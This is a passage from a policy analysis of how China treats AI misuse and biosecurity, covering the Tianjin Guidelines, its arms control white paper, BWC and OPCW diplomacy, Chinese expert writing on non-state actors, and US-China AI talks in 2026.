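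### Uptake in China and abroad

The InterAcademy Partnership and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent the Guidelines to their members, and translations exist in all six official UN languages. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) mentioned them in its guidance on responsible life science research. According to Xue, the WHO thus recognised the Guidelines as high-level principles. The WHO passage that Shang and Dando quote only lists them as the most recent of several initiatives that people writing codes of conduct can consult.

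The best-documented uses of the Guidelines in China are diplomatic. Xue presents them as a concrete biosecurity measure under the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's proposal for international security, and the government praises them in its 2025 arms control white paper. There is much less evidence of their effect on laboratories and companies. Nearly four years after the Guidelines appeared, the survey of Chinese DNA synthesis firms still found laxer screening of domestic orders. The Guidelines had evidently not made firms uniformly cautious, though this does not prove that they failed.

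Prestige was clearly one motive for the Guidelines, and their diplomatic use invites the criticism that it was the main one. Wang, in *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, linked the launch to China's wish for a bigger role in global biosecurity governance. Xue is open about this aim and treats the Guidelines as a "global public good" built on Chinese experience. Xue also observes that Western countries have exported their ideas by helping developing countries write codes. The motive does not make the principles worse, and they are hard to dismiss as propaganda because Americans took part in the drafting.

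### Steps towards AI

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025) is the nearest thing to an extension of the Tianjin Guidelines to AI. INHR, based in Geneva, helps run a dialogue among Chinese, American and other experts. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres endorsed the recommendations, as did several other Chinese organisations, including the research group Concordia AI. The InterAcademy Partnership was not among the listed endorsers.

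INHR recommends that governments involve AI and biotechnology companies in discussing future rules, including codes of conduct. It cites the Tianjin Guidelines only in a footnote, as a "useful example and precedent". INHR is inviting others to write something similar for AI, without changing the Guidelines' ten principles.

The recommendations themselves are much more specific. They cover both general-purpose models and models trained on biological data, and include safety tests before release, with thresholds based on a model's capabilities, though the thresholds are not set. INHR also defines biosecurity in AI to include protecting model weights and AI tools from theft and misuse, which removes most of the doubt about "data" and "expertise" in the Tianjin text. One recommendation is that governments consider limiting open access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts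 of sensitive biological data.

The recommendations describe the danger much as Framework 1.0 does. INHR warns of AI lowering the barriers to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" biological weapons, the same four verbs in the same order as in Framework 1.0, but does not mention non-experts. Elsewhere, the recommendations refer to malicious actors and counter-terrorism cooperation, which adds a terrorism framing to the professional one. Their proposals for DNA screening and for strengthening the BWC are closer to non-proliferation.

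These are recommendations from non-governmental organisations, and the Chinese government has not adopted them. Chinese experts have also not always treated the Guidelines as the starting point for AI. For example, the US-Chinese *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (NTI and CACDA, February 2026) names non-state actors but does not cite the Guidelines.

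The BWC could still take up the question. The working group that the 2022 conference created has scientific and technological developments on its agenda and was due to meet again in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The next Review Conference must take place by the end of 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. If China resubmitted the Guidelines there, it could add AI models to the list in Principle 3 with only a few words, though winning consensus for the Guidelines could be as hard as it was in 2022.

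## White papers, AI initiatives and statements to international bodies

Chinese diplomats discuss the misuse of AI in one set of papers and weapons of mass destruction in another. Most of the AI papers name terrorists or criminals as potential misusers but do not mention weapons of mass destruction. The arms control papers cover these weapons at length, including the risk that non-state actors will acquire them, but connect AI only with chemicals and the armed forces. The two main AI initiatives and the November 2025 arms control white paper contain nothing like the entry in Framework 2.0 on extremists or terrorists using AI to obtain such a weapon.

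### Terrorists in the AI initiatives

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, and TC260 wrote Framework 1.0 the next year to carry it out. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups", and in the next sentence asks states, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. It does not mention weapons of mass destruction.

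China's UN ambassador had already used similar language at the Security Council. In *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) warned that misuse of AI, or its abuse by "terrorist or extremist forces", would pose "a significant threat to international peace and security". The phrase has legal weight in the Council, which imposed Resolution 1540 on the same ground, but Zhang called only for dialogue and guiding principles on AI governance, not for binding rules. He also did not explain how terrorists with AI would threaten the peace. Weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks are both obvious possibilities.

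China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations circulated the Initiative under several UN agenda items, including the Biological Weapons Convention, sustainable development, information security and cybercrime (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). This is a small sign that the diplomats saw a link with biological weapons, but I would not read much into it, because missions often list every item that a document might touch. Nothing in the Initiative itself follows up the connection.

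Later AI texts are vaguer about misuse. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (July 2024) names the same three groups, but its concern is that they will use AI for "illegal activities". The same sentence also mentions the theft and leaking of personal information, which suggests that the drafters had ordinary crime in mind.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) no longer mentions terrorists. Most of its 13 points are about infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries. The tenth, on safety, proposes risk assessments, tiered management, an emergency response to AI threats and ways of tracing AI services "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". This point does not say who might misuse them or for what.

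| Text | Whom it names | What they might do with AI | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council remarks (2023) | "Terrorist or extremist forces" | Threaten international peace | None in this passage |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Terrorists, "extreme forces", transnational organised crime | Misuse it | None |
| Shanghai Declaration (July 2024) | Terrorists, extremist forces, transnational organised crime | "Illegal activities" | None in this passage |
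| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Nobody | "Misuse and abuse" | None |

TC260 put terrorists into the weapons entry for the first time in Framework 2.0, about seven weeks after the Action Plan appeared on 26 July 2025, so the table is not evidence that Chinese officials were losing interest in the subject. Framework 2.0 is for Chinese developers, who can act on a warning about training data, while the Action Plan is for foreign governments, particularly those that want computing power and models from China. A passage on weapons would not help to persuade those governments.

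The emphasis on supply continued in July 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued a further plan for international cooperation on AI. The plan's eight areas include high-quality data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

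### The arms control white paper

China's State Council Information Office published its arms control white paper on 27 November 2025, ten weeks after Framework 2.0. The paper is the fullest recent account of Chinese policy on weapons of mass destruction. According to its preface, it also sets out China's position on AI, but it discusses the two subjects together in only a few places.

| Part of the white paper | Non-state actors | AI |
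|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear terrorism; "non-state entities" seeking nuclear materials | Not mentioned |
| Missiles | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biosecurity | Bioterrorism | Not mentioned |
| Chemical weapons | Use by "any organization, or any individual" | Linked to dual-use chemicals |
| AI | Not mentioned | Military uses only |
| Non-proliferation | "Non-State actors acquiring WMD" | Not named, but covered by "scientific and technological progress" |

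The chemical part is the only one that links AI to a particular weapon of mass destruction. The government writes there that the "convergence" of technologies such as AI with security concerns about dual-use chemicals is becoming more prominent. The English wording is unclear, but it probably means that AI makes dual-use chemicals more worrying than they were. The government does not specify in that sentence who would misuse the chemicals or what AI would contribute, and the only response to AI in that part is an international workshop.

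The final chapter contains the strongest warning about non-state actors. The government says that progress in science and technology has led to a "more multifaceted risk of non-State actors acquiring WMD". That progress presumably includes AI, which the preface names as an emerging field, but the sentence would be just as true of gene synthesis or cheap drones. "More multifaceted" means that the risk has more sides, which is a weaker claim than saying that it has grown.

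In that chapter, the government proposes a non-proliferation response. It describes its export control law and its support for Resolution 1540, under which it works to keep "sensitive items" from non-state actors. It also mentions four training courses it co-hosted for Asia-Pacific officials who handle the resolution. The actors of concern are therefore much the same as in Framework 2.0, but TC260 wants to keep knowledge out of models, while the white paper proposes stopping goods at borders. Neither document mentions the other's remedy as a way of dealing with AI, although a government that took both remedies seriously would need to use them together.

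The omission of AI from the biosecurity part is harder to explain. The government warns there that new biotechnologies face "greater risks of misuse and abuse" and says that it "resolutely combats bioterrorism". A clause on AI would have fitted easily, and TC260 had named biological weapons in both versions of its framework. One possible reason is that the government could report the workshop on AI and chemicals as an achievement but had no equivalent in biology. Another is that the CAC is not among the agencies listed in the group that carries out the Biological Weapons Convention. The white paper names seven agencies, and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names nine, adding the commerce ministry and the customs administration.

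The white paper's section on AI covers only military applications and makes the usual commitments to keep AI under human control and oppose an arms race. It mentions "proliferation risks", but in this context the phrase probably refers to the spread of military AI systems, not to AI that helps someone make a biological weapon.

*Statements and Documents*, a list kept by the Arms Control Department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows Sun Xiaobo speaking in August 2026 as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs and in October as head of the Arms Control Department. The list also includes the chair's statement from that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The officials who would have to connect AI and biosecurity therefore already work in one office. If the texts on the two subjects remain separate, it is probably because the ministry finds it useful to say different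 things to different audiences, not because different officials write them.

### AI at the chemical weapons body

China has said more about AI at the OPCW than at any other weapons body. Most of it has been about training.

In June 2025 China and the OPCW held the organisation's first workshop on AI, in Shanghai. The next month, Tan (2025) told the Executive Council in *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation* that nearly 50 people from 29 countries had attended, 80% of them from the Global South. Tan presented the workshop as an example of the Global AI Governance Initiative in practice and as a step towards "bridging the intelligence divide". Tan said that AI posed "grave challenges" as well as opportunities, but the statement does not describe any challenge involving chemical weapons.

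By November the Chinese delegation was calling the same event a workshop on "AI and Chemical safety and security", a title that refers to the risk. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) goes further than Tan did, saying that technologies such as AI have a significant impact on how states implement the treaty and that China supports the OPCW's "in-depth participation in artificial intelligence governance". China also offered to host the workshop again in 2026.

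This is the clearest Chinese support for giving a weapons inspectorate some part in governing AI, but the lack of a concrete proposal weakens it. The delegation did not suggest, for instance, that states report on chemical design software or that inspectors learn how companies control access to it. In the same paragraph, it asked the OPCW to put the peaceful use of chemistry "in a more salient position". A Chinese text on the OPCW from the same month, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is no more specific. It calls on states to adapt the treaty to the latest technology and to analyse proliferation "in a scientific manner".

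Tan also argued that the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, exceeds the treaty's mandate, and opposed making such mechanisms permanent or expanding them. China objects that attribution turns a technical body into a political one, which is a serious concern when governments are accused. But attribution would also be one of the OPCW's more useful powers after a chemical attack by a non-state group, whether or not the group had used AI. Limiting it is therefore in some tension with giving the OPCW a larger role in AI.

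Before the white paper, China was already raising AI in connection with chemical weapons but not biological weapons. In October 2025, Ambassador Shen Jian addressed the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). In the passage on chemical weapons, Shen supported "actively addressing" the challenges of AI. In the passage on biological weapons, Shen said only that the world should not overlook the misuse of biotechnology, and recommended the Tianjin Guidelines.

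### AI and verification at the Biological Weapons Convention

At the Biological Weapons Convention, others have raised AI more often than China has, sometimes at meetings that China arranged. China has hosted two workshops on the treaty for Southeast Asian countries, in Shenzhen in October 2024 and in Guangzhou in November 2025. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), presentations in a session with international experts at the second workshop covered the dual-use implications of AI's convergence with biotechnology. China and other states then submitted a working paper on the workshop to that year's meeting of the treaty's members.

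The subject came up again in August 2026, when the working group on strengthening the treaty met in Geneva. Its Brazilian chair opened by citing recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. The daily reports by CBW Events record only one Chinese intervention that week, on the Tianjin Guidelines, and no Chinese remark on AI. This is only modest evidence that China was indifferent, since delegates did much of their work in private, in small groups.

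The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does not need an amendment to cover a pathogen designed with AI. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains the treaty's "general purpose criterion", which prohibits everything relevant unless the holder has a permitted purpose and keeps only the types and quantities that this purpose justifies. The ban therefore already covers pathogens and toxins that nobody has yet discovered, although the treaty has no way of checking compliance.

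In response, the Chinese government asks in the white paper for a "legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". Shen Jian told the First Committee that such a mechanism was the most effective way to ensure compliance. China took part in the earlier protocol negotiations, which stopped in 2001, and has since submitted a working paper on verification to the current group.

Verification would do little about the danger that TC260 describes. Inspectors can visit declared laboratories and check what a government has reported, but they are unlikely to find a few extremists with a downloaded model, whom no state would have declared. A protocol would be more useful against a government that used AI in a secret programme, a case that both versions of the framework leave out. The Chinese demand for verification therefore complements the framework by addressing the conduct of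 states.

The United States has also resisted the demand. At the February 2026 session, delegates argued over whether the group should refer to "possible legally-binding measures". Some said, as they had in 2022, that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others thought that a binding core could have non-binding additions. The United States proposed limiting the discussion of verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they hold. Many delegations objected, and some wanted verification to also cover Article X, on peaceful cooperation. In August, the United States again raised questions about the term "legally-binding".

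By the end of the August session, the group had agreed on nearly all of a list of topics that future talks on verification might cover. This is progress towards a further working group, which the 2027 Review Conference would set up, but a protocol is still a long way off.

In a December 2025 report, CBW Events doubts that states would trust a global AI system for verification, because in most cases nobody can see how such a system reached its results. China wants verification to build "mutual trust", so it would have reason to share that doubt if another country supplied the system.

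The scientific advisory mechanism that the working group has been drafting is a more promising place to address AI. It would report to states every year and could set up temporary groups on particular topics, including AI and biology, without reopening the treaty. But the mechanism is part of a package that needs consensus. CBW Events reports that, according to the treaty's support unit, 93.5% of the text was agreed after the August session, including passages that delegates had accepted only informally. Only five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December. CBW Events names only Iran and Russia, not China, as having raised objections in recent sessions.

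One of the disputed passages was a reference to the Tianjin Guidelines, a voluntary code that American experts helped to write. The 2022 Review Conference dropped the Guidelines without any public record of who had objected. In August 2026 the objection was recorded when the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. CBW Events does not report why. Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of the Guidelines. China answered that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". UNODA lists a joint statement by China, Brazil and Pakistan in support of the Guidelines among the documents of the August 2025 session.

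### Peaceful uses

In nearly all its arms control papers, China holds that every country has a right to civilian technology and that measures against weapons must not interfere with that right. This position has a basis in the treaties. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention deal with peaceful cooperation, and peaceful use is one of the three pillars of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the Chinese reading, countries gave up the weapons partly in return for access to the technology, so a supplier that refuses without good cause to sell it is breaking the agreement.

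In October 2021 China and a group of like-minded countries submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly, "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". It affirms the "inalienable right" of all states to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes, and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The Assembly adopted it that session and again at its 77th and 79th sessions.

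The State Council Information Office says that the first resolution "received broad support" and that the later ones passed "by an overwhelming majority", but it gives no vote counts. The General Assembly leaves out abstentions when it works out majorities, so the second phrase does not show how many countries abstained. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but Chinese diplomats can cite them. Shen Jian cited this one in October 2025, when he asked countries to implement it together with Resolution 1540 "in an integrated manner". In effect, the request attaches a condition to the Security Council's binding rule against non-state actors, so that a country that enforces the rule must also show that it is sharing technology.

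The objection comes from the countries that export the technology, many of them Western. CBW Events describes a long-running dispute in Geneva in which exporters want to keep the sovereign right to decide whether an export might contribute to a biological weapon, while importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. The exporters have a strong case in biology because the treaty has no inspectors. Nobody can check later what became of a piece of equipment, so the decision to sell may be the last chance to stop its misuse. A right to the "fullest possible exchange" would be hard to reconcile with such decisions unless governments could still refuse a sale on suspicion, which often rests on intelligence they will not publish.

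China replies that the exporters abuse this discretion. In the white paper, the government complains that a handful of countries follow a "small yard with high fences" approach, American officials' phrase for tight controls on selected technologies, and hold back developing countries in the name of non-proliferation. It supports the view of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, that states should deal with proliferation through universal, non-discriminatory agreements negotiated by all states. More broadly, the Chinese government's (2025) national security white paper, issued in May, opposes any "overstretching" of the concept of national security.

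China's criticism of export controls has some merit. A control written by a few rich countries is not neutral just because its title mentions weapons, and American restrictions on advanced chips have commercial as well as military effects. But China also takes part in the system it criticises. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and keeps up contacts with the Australia Group, in which exporters coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. It has its own list of dual-use goods, cited non-proliferation when it put European companies on its control list in July 2026, and that October proposed licences for the export of its most capable AI models. Its position is better understood as an objection to controls that other countries impose on their own authority than to export controls in general.

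China holds this position partly because of votes. Tan pointed out that developing countries make up the majority of the OPCW's 193 members. China speaks for their interests there and regularly associates itself with the statement that Uganda makes for the Non-Aligned Movement and China, as it did again in March 2026 (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). China would lose some of these countries' goodwill if it proposed restricting biological AI tools.

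The principle makes some AI controls much easier for China to accept than others. Training courses, voluntary codes and safety testing by each country at home raise no difficulty. A binding rule that all members of a treaty had negotiated would also be consistent with the principle, at least on paper, but limits that a small group of suppliers set for everyone else would not. The Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and asks for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms. An agreement among a few advanced countries to withhold the weights of biological models would conflict with both positions, even if those countries had a good reason for it.

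The position has some flexibility. In the Action Plan, the foreign ministry favours the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, which implies that sensitive ones need not be shared. In the same paragraph, it also calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Neither passage mentions biology or chemistry, but a Chinese official who wanted to support limits on a few dangerous models could cite the word "non-sensitive". The official would then have to agree with other countries on who decides what is sensitive.

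The Geneva talks suggest how slow that would be. The working group dealt with transfer controls under the heading of "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions and similar restrictions, and CBW Events called this probably the hardest remaining issue. Delegates even disagreed about whether to write "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited under the Convention". In August they did agree on one paragraph about transfer restrictions, after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said.

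### Accusations over military biology

Apart from any concern about terrorists, China and the United States each suspect the other's government of dangerous biological work. In April 2025, the US State Department said in its annual compliance report that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications during 2024 and was using AI in this work (The Washington Times, 2025). The department also raised concerns about Russia, North Korea and Iran.

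The American charge describes nearly the opposite of the case in Framework 2.0. The actor is a state with its own experts, so filtering the training data of public models would not affect it. The charge also stops short of claiming that China has biological weapons. Research on toxins can serve defence, for example by leading to treatments, and whether the treaty allows it depends on its purpose. The phrase "potential military applications" does not specify that purpose.

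China says it fully meets its obligations. The foreign ministry points out that it has filed a report under the treaty's confidence-building measures every year since 1989, with a section on biological defence research. These reports are a reasonable answer to a charge of secrecy, but a limited one, because each government decides what to include and nobody inspects the result. Chinese officials have repeatedly called on the United States to account for its own military biological activities, including at laboratories abroad. Russia has also regularly raised the issue of overseas military laboratories in Geneva, and was still pressing for language on its proposal in August 2026. In October 2021, China and Russia issued a joint statement on strengthening the treaty.

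The white paper criticises "a certain country", plainly the United States, over nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks, but the biosecurity part contains no such complaint. The government may have wanted to keep cooperation on biology possible, or to avoid inviting a comparison of military programmes.

Neither China nor the United States can prove its case to the other. China treats the lack of proof as a reason to have inspectors. The United States, which rejected the draft protocol in 2001, has long doubted that inspectors could tell a defensive programme from an offensive one, since both may use the same laboratories and organisms. AI makes that problem somewhat worse, because design work on a computer leaves less for an inspector to find than work with cultures and equipment, and a model that predicts how a toxin behaves can help make an antidote as well as a weapon.

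## Talks with the United States and Chinese expert writing on non-state actors

Beijing and Washington cannot settle their accusations about each other's military biology, but neither wants a terrorist to use AI to make a weapon. Experts in both countries have therefore proposed misuse by non-state actors as a subject for cooperation between the two governments. The two presidents agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI, and US officials had said beforehand that non-state actors would be on the agenda. But neither government mentioned biological weapons or any other weapon of mass destruction in the wording on AI that followed.

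### The case for common ground

Much of the case comes from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run it since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these talks with helping to prepare the first official US-Chinese meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

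Members of both delegations wrote the essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In the first, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the best models and that both countries are possible targets. He finds biological weapons particularly worrying because AI could guide untrained people through making them.

Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common safety guidelines, including limits on answers about chemical and biological weapons. This would stop attackers from simply choosing the more permissive country's models, a practice he calls "safety arbitrage". The guidelines would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. He also proposes that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and that they set up an emergency channel in case a group attacks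 one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other.

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral student at CISS, adds a political reason in the same collection, which is that cooperation against third parties does not require either country to hold back its own AI. This is probably the idea's main attraction, but it also means the two governments could cooperate fully against terrorists without resolving the dispute over state programmes.

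Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports Chan's proposals but doubts they are enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear sites because they are not large or distinctive. He favours screening people who want advanced DNA synthesis tools and thinks such efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose.

### The Tsinghua volume

In March 2026 CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a volume on the misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security. It followed separate dialogues in Munich that February with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. The six chapters are expert opinion, not government policy, though officials may well read them because CISS does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries.

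The most detailed chapter on weapons is by Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS. She argues that AI makes dangerous experiments easier for amateurs to attempt by condensing expert knowledge and bringing scattered information together, though it will not give anyone a new weapon overnight. This is uplift, although she does not use the term. She reports that in tests OpenAI ran with outside experts, a model without safeguards helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than traditional searches did. She also cites a 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation, in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on a laboratory task involving a dangerous virus.

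Xiao acknowledges that a model can help someone plan a chemical synthesis but cannot carry it out or check the result, and that there is still little evidence of actual misuse by non-state actors. Her examples all involve American models, so they do not show how much a Chinese model would help.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, covers more weapons in less detail. He warns that AI could help non-state groups develop, transport and deploy nuclear weapons and missiles cheaply and in secret. He offers no evidence for this and does not address the need for fissile material. On biology, he mentions both bioterrorism and "biological crime", which would include a poisoning with no political aim. He also describes attackers who plant flaws in the AI models inside a nuclear command system and then blackmail the government that owns it. Framework 2.0's entry on terrorists and weapons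 does not cover that danger, because the attackers would not need to acquire a weapon.

Lu is more concerned about the effect on relations between states. AI-assisted attacks are hard to trace, so a group could stage one in another country's name. Governments that feel insecure may then speed up their AI programmes and relax their safety rules.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, writes specifically about terrorists' use of large language models, but gives weapons of mass destruction only one sentence. He says that the models make chemical and biological knowledge easier to understand, which weakens the information barrier that has kept terrorist groups from developing such weapons. The actual incidents he cites involve propaganda and radicalisation. For example, after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated a video in which an AI-generated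 newsreader announced the attack. Sun concedes that terrorist groups' use of these models is still scattered and experimental.

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes China's domestic defences against misuse. He defines non-state actors broadly, to include companies, universities and charities as well as terrorist groups. He says Chinese governance combines state regulation, company responsibility, industry self-discipline and reports from the public. His examples include removing illegal AI products, labelling AI-generated content and a set of safety commitments under which 18 companies disclosed 43 practices. He lists the Biosecurity Law among the relevant statutes but does not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. If he knew of a rule on weapons knowledge in AI models, he would have had good reason to mention it.

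The last two chapters are Chinese versions of replies to Chan's essay. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the danger depends on circumstances as well as on the technology. In the Chinese version, he writes that AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only when three conditions exist together: weak laboratory oversight, access to materials across borders, and practical know-how shared online. In the milder English version, the tools become "most dangerous" in combination with such conditions. The Chinese wording is too strong, since someone who already works in a laboratory may not need materials from abroad. But the argument usefully directs attention to laboratories and DNA suppliers as well as to AI models.

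Zheng's chapter draws on the nuclear non-proliferation system, which he says combines controls on materials, national responsibility for companies and individuals, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He argues that governments cannot copy this system for AI because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to reproduce. He still wants a form of "non-proliferation" for AI, aimed at the most dangerous uses rather than the technology as a whole. He worries about terrorists, criminals and hackers, so his chapter, like Resolution 1540, responds to a terrorist threat with non-proliferation measures.

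The authors' proposals vary a good deal in ambition.

| Author | Proposals for action at home | Proposals for joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | Set duties according to a group's capabilities and level of risk | Joint tests of advanced models; a binding convention with minimum security reviews for open models |
| Xiao | Test models with outside experts before release; restrict those with proven CBRN capabilities | Shared norms on which capabilities need special care |
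| Sun | Hold open-model developers responsible for models after release | Share counter-terrorism data; bring powerful models under multilateral export controls |
| Li | Monitor risks, report incidents, verify users' identities and limit the deployment of high-risk models | Share good practice through open platforms |
| Qi | Strengthen institutions and technical safeguards | Parallel limits on chemical and biological answers; small technical exchanges; joint discussion of scenarios |
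| Zheng | None specific to China | Resume official talks, agree on "red lines" and take them to the United Nations |

Xiao and Sun go further than China's published standards. Xiao's rule would restrict a model for containing knowledge about weapons, which none of those standards does. Sun's proposal on export controls is in tension with the Chinese argument that security measures must not obstruct peaceful uses of technology. He admits that current American controls mostly serve competition, but thinks they also help to keep powerful models from unidentified users. Seven months later, China's commerce ministry proposed export licences for the largest Chinese models. There is no sign that Sun influenced the ministry, and China would run the licensing alone, whereas he wanted several countries to act together.

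### Where the authors see disagreement

None of the six authors reports that China and the United States disagree about whether AI-assisted weapons are dangerous. According to Xiao, countries broadly agree that disinformation and cyberattacks are the near-term risks, and that a CBRN attack is less likely but would have extremely severe consequences.

The disagreements Xiao describes are about how to judge risk and what to call the subject. Some people start from the user's intentions, others from the effects on society. She connects this with a shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" in Britain and the United States. Britain, for instance, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. She accepts that governments put national security first, but argues that the new language draws AI into geopolitical rivalry and leaves less room for cooperation. Since *anquan* means both "safety"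 and "security", Xiao has to use a term closer to "securitisation" for "security".

Other authors emphasise mistrust. Sun writes that the major powers hesitate to share intelligence and AI models for counter-terrorism because they fear leaks. Zheng attributes the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks to differences over technology policy, security and strategic competition, and then to a change of government in Washington. Qi is concerned about development, so he would accept limits on clearly defined high-risk uses but not broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. That distinction may be hard to maintain in biology, where so much is dual-use.

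### What the governments agreed in May and September

Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury signalled that he and Xi would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors", Hass and Chan write in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI.

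Chinese experts wanted the dialogue to cover misuse of AI by non-state actors. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Xiao wrote two days before the May summit that one of the most pressing risks was the spread of attack capabilities to these actors in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A CISS article recommended that the renewed talks address misuse by non-state actors, failures of advanced systems and risks to society as a whole. In July, a speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said both countries were clearly worried about malicious non-state actors gaining these capabilities.

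Economic officials have been prominent in the preparations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was responsible for preparing Trump's May visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI in September during consultations on trade. If the same officials run the dialogue, they will need specialists from other departments for any useful discussion of pathogens.

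Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's Chinese text of an eight-point consensus from the visit has one item on AI: the two sides would set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and establish a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same points in English. The White House announced the same dialogue, timetable and channel, as Le360's *Les États-Unis et la Chine ouvrent «un canal de communication» sur l’IA* (2026) reports.

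The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua kept "artificial intelligence" in both Chinese and English. The difference is mostly one of presentation, but the American term suggests very powerful general systems. Talks under that name might pay less attention to a small, specialised biology model, even though it could matter more for weapons.

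Other items in the consensus are more specific about weapons and criminals. One states that Iran must keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Another describes joint police work on new psychoactive drugs and the chemicals used to make them, which led to the arrest of dozens of suspects in the two countries. The police can therefore cooperate against non-state actors who misuse chemicals. The item on AI names no weapon or actor and does not define "incident". The term might cover a case in which a model helped someone work on a pathogen, but it might also cover a cyberattack or a technical failure.

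### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account of US aims, saying that he expects the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). His reported remarks do not mention tests of biological and chemical knowledge, but such an exchange could easily include them, and a discussion of testing would be the most natural place to raise the subject.

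Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both sides to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

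Bessent described a narrower agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The agreement resembles the two countries' 2024 understanding on human control over nuclear weapons. It concerns the armed forces of states, whereas the Treasury had spoken of non-state actors in May.

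| Meeting | Chinese wording on AI | US wording on AI | Misuse for weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits"; incident channel | "Super intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen, November | Guard against safety risks; keep AI under human control | "Joint guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Not mentioned |

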